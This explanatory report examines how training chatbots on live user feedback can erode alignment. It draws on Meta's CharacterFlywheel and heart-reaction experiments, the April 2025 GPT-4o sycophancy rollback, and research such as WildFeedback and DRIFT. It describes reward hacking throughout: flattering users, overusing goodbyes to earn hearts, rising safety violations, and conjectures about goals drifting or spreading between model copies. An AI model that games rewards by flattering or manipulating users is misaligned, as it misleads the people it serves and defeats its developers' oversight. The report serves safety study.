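# Keeping learning from live user feedback from eroding an AI system's alignment

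## How a deployed AI system learns from its users

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Developers set those probabilities through training, which adjusts the billions of numbers (the weights) inside the model. Training used to end at release, but some companies now continue it afterwards using what their customers say and do, such as giving a thumbs-up or heart reaction, keeping an edit, or sending an annoyed follow-up message.

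Feedback from real users is attractive because they ask for things that no paid tester would think of, and they react without being paid. But a reaction mostly shows whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, and people can be pleased by replies that are false or bad for them. A system that learns from reactions may therefore become more useful but less trustworthy. The worry is that this learning will erode its alignment, which is roughly how far it acts in line with what its developers and users want, including being honest and refusing to help with serious harm.

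A policy is the rule by which a system, or a clinician, chooses an action in a situation. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies. The baseline policy is the trusted one already in use. An update is a new version trained on data gathered since an earlier version. Policy drift is the change in behaviour that builds up over one or more updates, measured against a fixed baseline.

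### Once round the loop

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) gives an unusually full account of such a loop. It describes how Meta took a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

In each round, Meta logs users' conversations with the live version, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and caps any one chatbot character at 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then compare pairs of replies. Meta uses their choices and records of what users did to train reward models, which predict the feedback a reply would receive. It then adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour replies that the reward models score highly. Next, Meta runs a week-long A/B test, typically sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compares how often and how much people use each. If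 the new version wins, it goes live, and its conversations are used in the next round.

The loop worked by that test, since seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The gains reached 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all).

On-policy data is produced by the same version of the policy that is being trained, so it goes stale as soon as the policy changes. When Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model, the copy trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic beat the copy trained on older prompts by 10.6% in engagement depth. This gives developers a reason to collect new data and retrain quickly. Meta took over a year to produce its 15 versions, while Cursor has retrained its coding model several times a day.

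Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three ways a deployed AI system can learn. A chatbot can adapt within a conversation because earlier messages remain in its context, but it loses that adaptation when the session ends. It can also save notes to an external store and retrieve them in later sessions, which is how the memory features of commercial chatbots work. Finally, its weights can change. The first two mechanisms leave the model unchanged, and a developer can undo their effects by wiping the conversation or deleting the note. A weight change can't be singled out and deleted in the same way, and if all users share one model, what it learns from some users affects everyone.

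Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "continual learning" only for systems that adapt automatically, which excludes new versions that a company decides to release. Meta's loop is not continual learning under this definition. The difference matters for safety because a company that releases versions can test each update and reject it before release.

### What the training maximises

Training needs a number to push up. Nobody can compute "good for the user", so developers use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The reward model's score is the usual one. The standard objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

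$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a conversation so far, drawn from a collection $D$, and $y$ is a reply drawn from the policy. The term $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward for that reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier policy, often the one that training started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

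$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours replies that the old one rarely gave. Computed with natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

A toy case shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan and the model has only two possible replies, one flattering and one frank. The reference model flatters 10% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery at 1 and frankness at 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the objective flatters about 23% of the time and sits 0.07 nats from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$ it flatters more than 99.9% of the time, at a distance of about 2.3 nats. The penalty would hold back a change towards accuracy in just the same way,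 because it depends on distance and not on whether the change is a good one. (What a limit on KL can guarantee is a longer story.)

The toy model is reward hacking, which means it raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal or that damage it. It does this through sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

When a reward model trained on user traffic compared replies from version 12 of Meta's chatbot with its predecessor's, the new version's win rate was 70.7%, while successful versions usually scored 50–65%. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the share of replies containing emojis rose sharply. The new version's win rate had already been only 43.7% on a second reward model, trained on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the first reward model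 scored unreliably, and they now keep such win rates below 65%.

That rule is sensible, but the A/B test exposed the problem only because people used the chatbot less. The test would have passed a hack that kept people chatting, because engagement is itself a proxy for whether the chatbot helps anyone.

Meta's training included a KL penalty, but the reference model was a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so it shifted as training went on. Such a penalty can keep each step small without limiting how far the model drifts from the original overall.

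### Three ways to turn reactions into updates

The most direct method is to train a reward model on user behaviour. Nie and colleagues tried five signals, and for most of them trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a reply would trigger the signal. Two signals were reliable enough to use: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Both agreed well with the annotators' preferences when used to compare versions of the chatbot.

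Even so, Meta decided against maximising these scores directly. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to get clicks learns to flatter. The scores also depended partly on the mood of earlier turns. Meta therefore used the scores only to help rank several candidate replies that the chatbot wrote to a real message, and then trained the chatbot to imitate the best ones. This still passes on some of the bias, but much less than thousands of steps of direct optimisation would.

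**Mining complaints for preference pairs.** Most users never press a feedback button, but they do write messages like "that's wrong, do it again". These can be used to build preference pairs, which are a better and a worse reply to the same conversation. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. GPT-4's labels agreed moderately well with those of human experts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

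In the main version of the dataset, each pair uses the reply that drew the complaint as the worse response. GPT-4 summarises what the user seemed to want, then uses that summary to write the better response. Training on the resulting 20,281 pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies with those of a fixed reference model and the score is corrected for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical queries, Phi 3's win rate rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. Training on these pairs usually gave better results than training on an established dataset that GPT-4 had labelled without user feedback, but with Alibaba's Qwen 2 model, the older dataset did slightly better on two of four scores.

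Only half of each pair came from the user, who had a real complaint but was never asked whether GPT-4's new reply was any better. Some of what users want is also bad, so Shi and colleagues filtered out some conversations and added an instruction that the new reply should be safe. They acknowledge that these measures are not foolproof.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, do without the stronger model. They keep the reply that annoyed the user as the worse half and let the model being trained write the better half, after showing it the complaint and telling it to improve. They then train on the pairs, generate new better halves with the updated model, and train again. The method of training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It minimises the average of

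$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the better reply, $y^-$ the worse one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, with both measured against a frozen reference model. The $\beta$ comes from the KL-penalised objective above.

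After two rounds of training on the full data, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of hard queries from real users, rose from 48.66 to 51.69, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. A 14-billion-parameter model also gained, although its win rate fell from 48.6% to 45.3% between the first and second rounds.

A more surprising result came from SPIN, a rival method that used the replies that had satisfied users as its good examples. Two rounds of SPIN lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score to 37.86. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed set of good examples, which goes stale. The praised replies also came from older ChatGPT models, so the training may simply have taught a newer model to imitate weaker ones, and the result does not show that praise is useless.

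**Learning from hindsight.** A third approach dispenses with labels and pairs altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has seen the user's next message. So they show the model that message early, and ask how it changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original reply. For the token $y_i$, with $o$ standing for the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ for the reply up to that point, the learning signal is

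$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers yes and adds a sentence of explanation, and the user objects. When the model is given the objection, it assigns the words of the explanation a lower probability, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes them rarer. If the user changes the subject instead, $A_i$ stays close to zero. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher.

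Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 interactions from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every main benchmark, including AlpacaEval 2, where it rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (37.9% to 46.1%) but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Training the 4B model to imitate the logged replies instead halved its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the logged replies, so the data was off-policy and the training only approximates learning from live users.

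In a separate test, a model learned from a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, it beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. This is welcome if the user wants brevity, but less so if the user wants evasion or help with something dangerous. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method does not by itself separate benign signals from hostile ones. Its basic loss also has no term that ties the model to a fixed baseline, because its KL divergence pulls the model towards what it would say in hindsight.

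The evidence for gains from mined pairs and hindsight relies heavily on AI judges, which are unreliable here. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. Among cases from real conversations where only the revision that used the feedback fixed the fault, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for a large model and 54% for a small one. For real conversations, however, the check on which revision had fixed the fault was rough. If the result holds generally, benchmarks scored by AI judges may understate what feedback contributes. These benchmarks were also not designed to detect whether a model has become more flattering.

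The other gap is time, because those gains come from one or two rounds on logged conversations or from short simulations, whereas a live loop runs for months. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained very small models every night on their own day's work, in 127 runs of up to a simulated year. A separate model, the reader, interpreted the simulated users' reactions and selected which attempts to learn from. One version of the reader counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A stricter version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the ideal for two weeks before they slowly declined. In customer-service tasks, the simulated customers could not see whether the job had been done. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which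 the customer had said thank you. Commercial models are vastly larger, so we can infer little about them from the collapse rates. The customer-service result is harder to dismiss, because interpreting reactions more skilfully cannot recover something the user did not know.

### What it means for alignment to erode

A tester can measure the erosion of alignment by tracking how often the model endorses a user's false claim, complies with a harmful request, deceives the user, or reports that a task succeeded when it failed. Let $m(\pi)$ be one of these rates for a policy $\pi$. Alignment has eroded after $T$ updates if $m(\pi_T)$ exceeds $m(\pi_0)$ by more than chance would explain, where $\pi_0$ is a fixed baseline policy.

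Comparing each update with a fixed earlier version of the system can reveal gradual changes that comparing it with the previous update would miss. Suppose each update raises compliance with harmful requests by half a percentage point, and the test cannot detect changes smaller than one point. Every update passes when the developer compares it with the one before, but after 20 updates the rate is ten points higher.

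Noise makes drift hard to measure, because a model answers differently each time and AI judges make mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests a method from measurement science. Researchers first test an unchanged model repeatedly to learn how much apparent drift is noise, then train the model on known amounts of bad data to see which amounts the test detects. The study used medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful answers. The resulting drift was concentrated in particular traits, so a single overall score would have missed it.

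Alignment can erode even when no user is malicious. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning (further training) on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its security tests, then learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. Six months later, it has more knowledge of how to exploit software than the version that passed.

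### Could learning on the job change a system's goals?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning after release could change what a system is trying to achieve, not just how often it shows particular behaviors. It describes three ways this could happen.

One way that learning from users could erode alignment is that developers lose control over generalisation, meaning how lessons from one setting carry over to others. Before release, a company can choose its training tasks carefully. Afterwards, customers choose the tasks, and some will reward bad habits, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time. There is some evidence for this. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training models on one narrow kind of misbehaviour made them misbehave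 much more widely. Those models were trained deliberately, though, so it is an inference that the same could happen through ordinary use after release.

Another is "value systematisation". A system that reflects on its aims may start to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader principle, as a person might move from everyday morality to strict utilitarianism, and then follow that principle where it conflicts with the original aims. If the system's updates persist, its conclusions do too. This is conjecture, and according to the post, other researchers doubt that such systems would reflect on their goals at all.

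Finally, if many copies of a model share a memory or a stream of weight updates, a goal that arises in one could spread to the rest, and goals that favour gaining influence might spread best. Chatbot personas have reportedly spread through users who copy prompts for one another, but direct spread through shared updates is again conjecture.

The post adds that safety training and testing have so far come last, just before release, and that any later learning removes the advantage of that order. This practical concern doesn't depend on a theory about goals. According to the post, the dangers will probably be much worse where updates are unlimited in size and impossible to read, but companies are somewhat unlikely to offer such systems to the public.

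### The medical parallel

Doctors and statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They want to improve treatment by using records of past patients or by adjusting a trial while it runs, but they must do so without harming the people who supply the data.

| Medicine | Language model |
|---|---|
| Patient's history | Conversation so far |
| Treatment | Reply |
| Clinician's habit | Current model |
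| Health outcome | Benefit to the user |

The match is weakest in the last row. A hospital usually knows whether a patient survived, but a chatbot company rarely learns whether its advice helped anyone and has only engagement data instead. Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements used in trials in place of the outcomes that matter to patients.

Both fields therefore face the same three questions. The first is how far an update may move a system from a trusted policy, and how to keep many small moves from adding up to a large one. The second is how a developer can stop a system from gaming the signals it learns from, which are only stand-ins for benefit. The third is whether a safety guarantee that holds for one version still holds after a hundred updates.

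## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short explanation the following week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### From rollout to rollback

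The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

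By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to act, and late that night it made a temporary fix by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. A system prompt is easy to edit but influences replies less than training does, as OpenAI later noted in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied its next major model. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

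The version OpenAI restored, which it described as more balanced, also had problems. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included it when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had also received a series of puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. So the rollback removed the drift from one update but not any that had built up before it.

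### The cause that OpenAI proposed

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Staff develop and test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one updated model.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Although each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

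For example, suppose someone shows the chatbot a few weak poems and asks whether to quit their job to write full-time. The chatbot could give a frank reply or a flattering one, and training favours whichever has the larger weighted sum of rewards.

| Reward | Weight | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Personal touch | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

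On the primary reward alone, the frank reply scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.50. The frank reply still scores higher if the developer adds only the thumbs-up reward (0.96 to 0.86) or only the reward for a personal touch (0.92 to 0.82). With both added, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.18 to 1.08. The weight on the primary reward never changed, but the two added rewards together favor flattery by more than the primary reward favors frankness. A developer who tested each addition separately would have seen the frank reply score higher each time.

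A slightly higher reward for flattery can be enough to make a model flatter most of the time, because training amplifies small differences in reward. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, with $\beta = 0.02$ and a reference model that flatters 10% of the time, the best policy flatters about 94% of the time if flattery earns 0.10 more reward than frankness, and less than 0.1% of the time if it earns 0.10 less.

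The real case was messier. OpenAI did not publish its weights or say that the memory and data changes worked through rewards. It called its explanation an "early assessment", in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they do not describe an experiment that established this.

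The usual experiment would be an ablation, in which developers retrain the model with one change left out and see whether the fault disappears. OpenAI published none. Leaving out the thumbs data would take one extra training run, but finding out how three changes interact would take up to eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Without such a comparison, the incident can show that an experienced company with several layers of testing released a badly sycophantic model after adding user feedback to its training. It can't show how much of the fault came from the feedback, or how often training of this kind goes wrong. (Meta has since measured a trade-off of this sort directly, using heart reactions.)

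### Why the release checks let it through

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The update generally did well on them, but none tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the launch process did not yet use their work. A sycophancy test was already feasible. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had built one in 2022.

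Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly tested for direct harms that a malicious user might cause and for poor answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, OpenAI also tested for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time rather than to decide whether to release a model. A chatbot could pass all of these evaluations and still tell a well-meaning user that a bad plan was brilliant.

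The A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and their usage patterns. The update did well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates and that, according to four employees, users preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back the next day.

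This result should not have reassured anyone about sycophancy, because the ratings measured approval, which OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will do well on a test of approval, and a bigger test will make the result more precise without removing that bias. Return visits were a somewhat different measure, but they also reflect how appealing a chatbot is. OpenAI's model behaved in ways that brought users back, unlike version 12 of Meta's chatbot, which people used less.

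Expert testers also talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear a warning this was. In OpenAI's second account, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said it had found HH too inclined to prolong conversations and too effusive in validating the user. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

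OpenAI acknowledges that it overruled the testers. Despite their unease, it launched the update because the evaluations and A/B test were good and users who had tried the model liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison took OpenAI's description of vibe checks as more evidence that the AI industry runs on vibes, but in this case OpenAI relied on its metrics even though the testers' concerns were justified.

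The full launch exposed within two days what the A/B test had missed, although both put the same model in front of real users. The difference was probably in the kind of feedback OpenAI received. The A/B test reduced users' reactions to averages, which can rise even when a minority finds the replies absurd. After the launch, that minority could explain publicly what was wrong. OpenAI said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

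### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

The most important promise was that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality would become grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI committed to acting on imperfect measurements or on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It also said that it would

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
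- give hands-on testing more weight
- in some cases, let volunteers try an early "alpha" version
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- put heavy weight on long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback
- let users choose between default personalities.

OpenAI had sycophancy evaluations by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit sycophantic replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are big improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, and it compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn in April.

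OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. This is a reasonable approach, but a model could learn to flatter in ways the scorer doesn't recognise. OpenAI does not say whether it used a separate scorer for the final evaluation. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that making sycophancy subtler is an improvement in the short term, but that targeting one bad behaviour will not work in the long run. The argument is based on how training works and is not backed by an experiment.

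Hill and Valentino-DeVries report on a related evaluation in which the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that emerged over long conversations.

OpenAI also kept some of its smaller promises. Users can now pick a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". When OpenAI made GPT-5 slightly warmer, after complaints that it was too formal, it announced the change and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, quotes that announcement and complains that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies.

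Offline testing has also become broader. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a check closer to ordinary use, which OpenAI piloted before releasing a later model. Staff took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This check can estimate before release how often a fault would occur, but only if someone has thought to label that fault.

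OpenAI kept learning from users after the update. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides which model should answer each message, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and which replies they prefer. The company also uses feedback to test its models, which is safer because it does not directly push them towards pleasing users. Its factual tests for the August 2026 models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), include conversations in which users had flagged factual errors.

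The promise to block launches is the hardest to check from outside. The safety evaluations that OpenAI published for those August 2026 models cover emotional reliance but not sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally. The same document describes a decision uncomfortably like the one in April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said that it would investigate the disparity. As in 2025, OpenAI gave a live test more weight than a warning, but this test measured the harm itself, whereas the earlier one measured whether people liked the model. That makes the newer test much more trustworthy,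 but how much more depends on whether the experiment was large enough to catch rare failures, and OpenAI gives no figures for that.

Commercial pressure has also persisted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

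### What the lawsuits allege

On 14 October 2026 eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly claim the company advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase their engagement and dependency. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and there are dozens of private suits. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

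The states' allegation goes well beyond what OpenAI has admitted. The company admits that the April update was sycophantic, that it had no launch test for sycophancy, and that it overruled its testers. Employees say that return visits also counted in the update's favour. None of this shows that OpenAI set out to make a flattering chatbot to hook people, and its quick rollback is some evidence that it had no such aim with this update.

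The link between the update and the worst reported harms is also weak. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. But the April version was live for less than a week, and some of the conversations started earlier. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Such cases raise questions about GPT-4o's behavior over many months and about its safeguards, which OpenAI has acknowledged can degrade in long conversations.

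California's courts have consolidated many of the private suits, and families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco in early December 2026, as KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. There appears to be no verdict or official finding yet on the April update itself.

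## Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of its thumbs-up reward on GPT-4o. Meta did test a comparable reward, based on heart emojis, on its assistant, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described the experiment about ten weeks after OpenAI's rollback. The researchers trained three versions of one model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies likely to earn a heart, then let live users talk to all three. Comparing the versions could show how the benefits and side effects changed as the reward grew stronger.

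### From hearts to a reward

A user of Meta AI can press and hold on a reply and choose a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they are clearly positive, because Meta has enough users to collect them in large numbers, and because people who give them are more likely to come back.

The team gathered a million replies and labelled each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about a thousand would have had hearts at the natural rate, so the team raised the share of hearted replies to 10%. They adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to read up to ten turns of conversation and estimate the chance that the latest reply would receive a heart.

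A heart on one reply doesn't show what the user would have thought of a different reply to the same message. To test how much this matters, the team took a public dataset of paired preferences, removed one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. The model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply.

On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model scored a hearted reply above an unhearted one about 85% of the time. The team also used it to score replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that those versions had produced in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the score as a release check, provided that developers also test helpfulness, factuality and safety.

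Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards, each with its own prompts. A helpfulness reward scored replies to general and reasoning prompts, a safety reward scored replies to deliberately provocative prompts, and the heart model (the "Love" reward) scored replies to messages from real users. The model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best one, while a KL penalty limited its distance from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. Love had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version.

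### What each dose did

Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
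| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Chance is very unlikely to explain the larger gain, but the evidence for the smaller one is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. If that clustering increased the variance by a fifth, the interval would include zero.

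Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because this kind of score has no natural zero. The gap between two scores is meaningful because it predicts how often annotators would prefer one reply to the other. If the published figures are on the reward model's original scale, annotators would prefer the baseline to the aggressive version roughly 56% of the time, and to the moderate version about 52% of the time.

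Safety violations rose by a similar amount at both weights on Love. Perhaps a small weight is enough to cause most of the increase, or perhaps the change is partly noise between training runs, since each weight had only one run. The paper's introduction describes a rise in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". This description is generous, because the version with the 28% rise also lost the most helpfulness.

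### Sending love, and saying goodbye

The aggressive version overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When a user typed gibberish or just "ok", the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The heart model learned to predict more hearts for goodbyes, and the chatbot learned to exploit this.

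*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) offers a useful way to describe the problem. A user leaves positive feedback only if they like the reply and also bother to react, so

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{liked}) \times P(\text{reacts} \mid \text{liked}).$$

Suppose 80% of users like a useful answer and one in a thousand of them gives it a heart, while 60% like a farewell and three in a thousand of them give it one. The farewell then gets more than twice as many hearts (from 0.18% of users, against 0.08%), although fewer users like it.

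Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version's rate of goodbyes nearly tripled. Its gain in hearts was about a third of the aggressive version's, while its increase in goodbyes was about 60% of the aggressive version's. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples comparing the moderate version with the baseline, the higher-scoring reply to a greeting begins "Hello! It was nice chatting with you."

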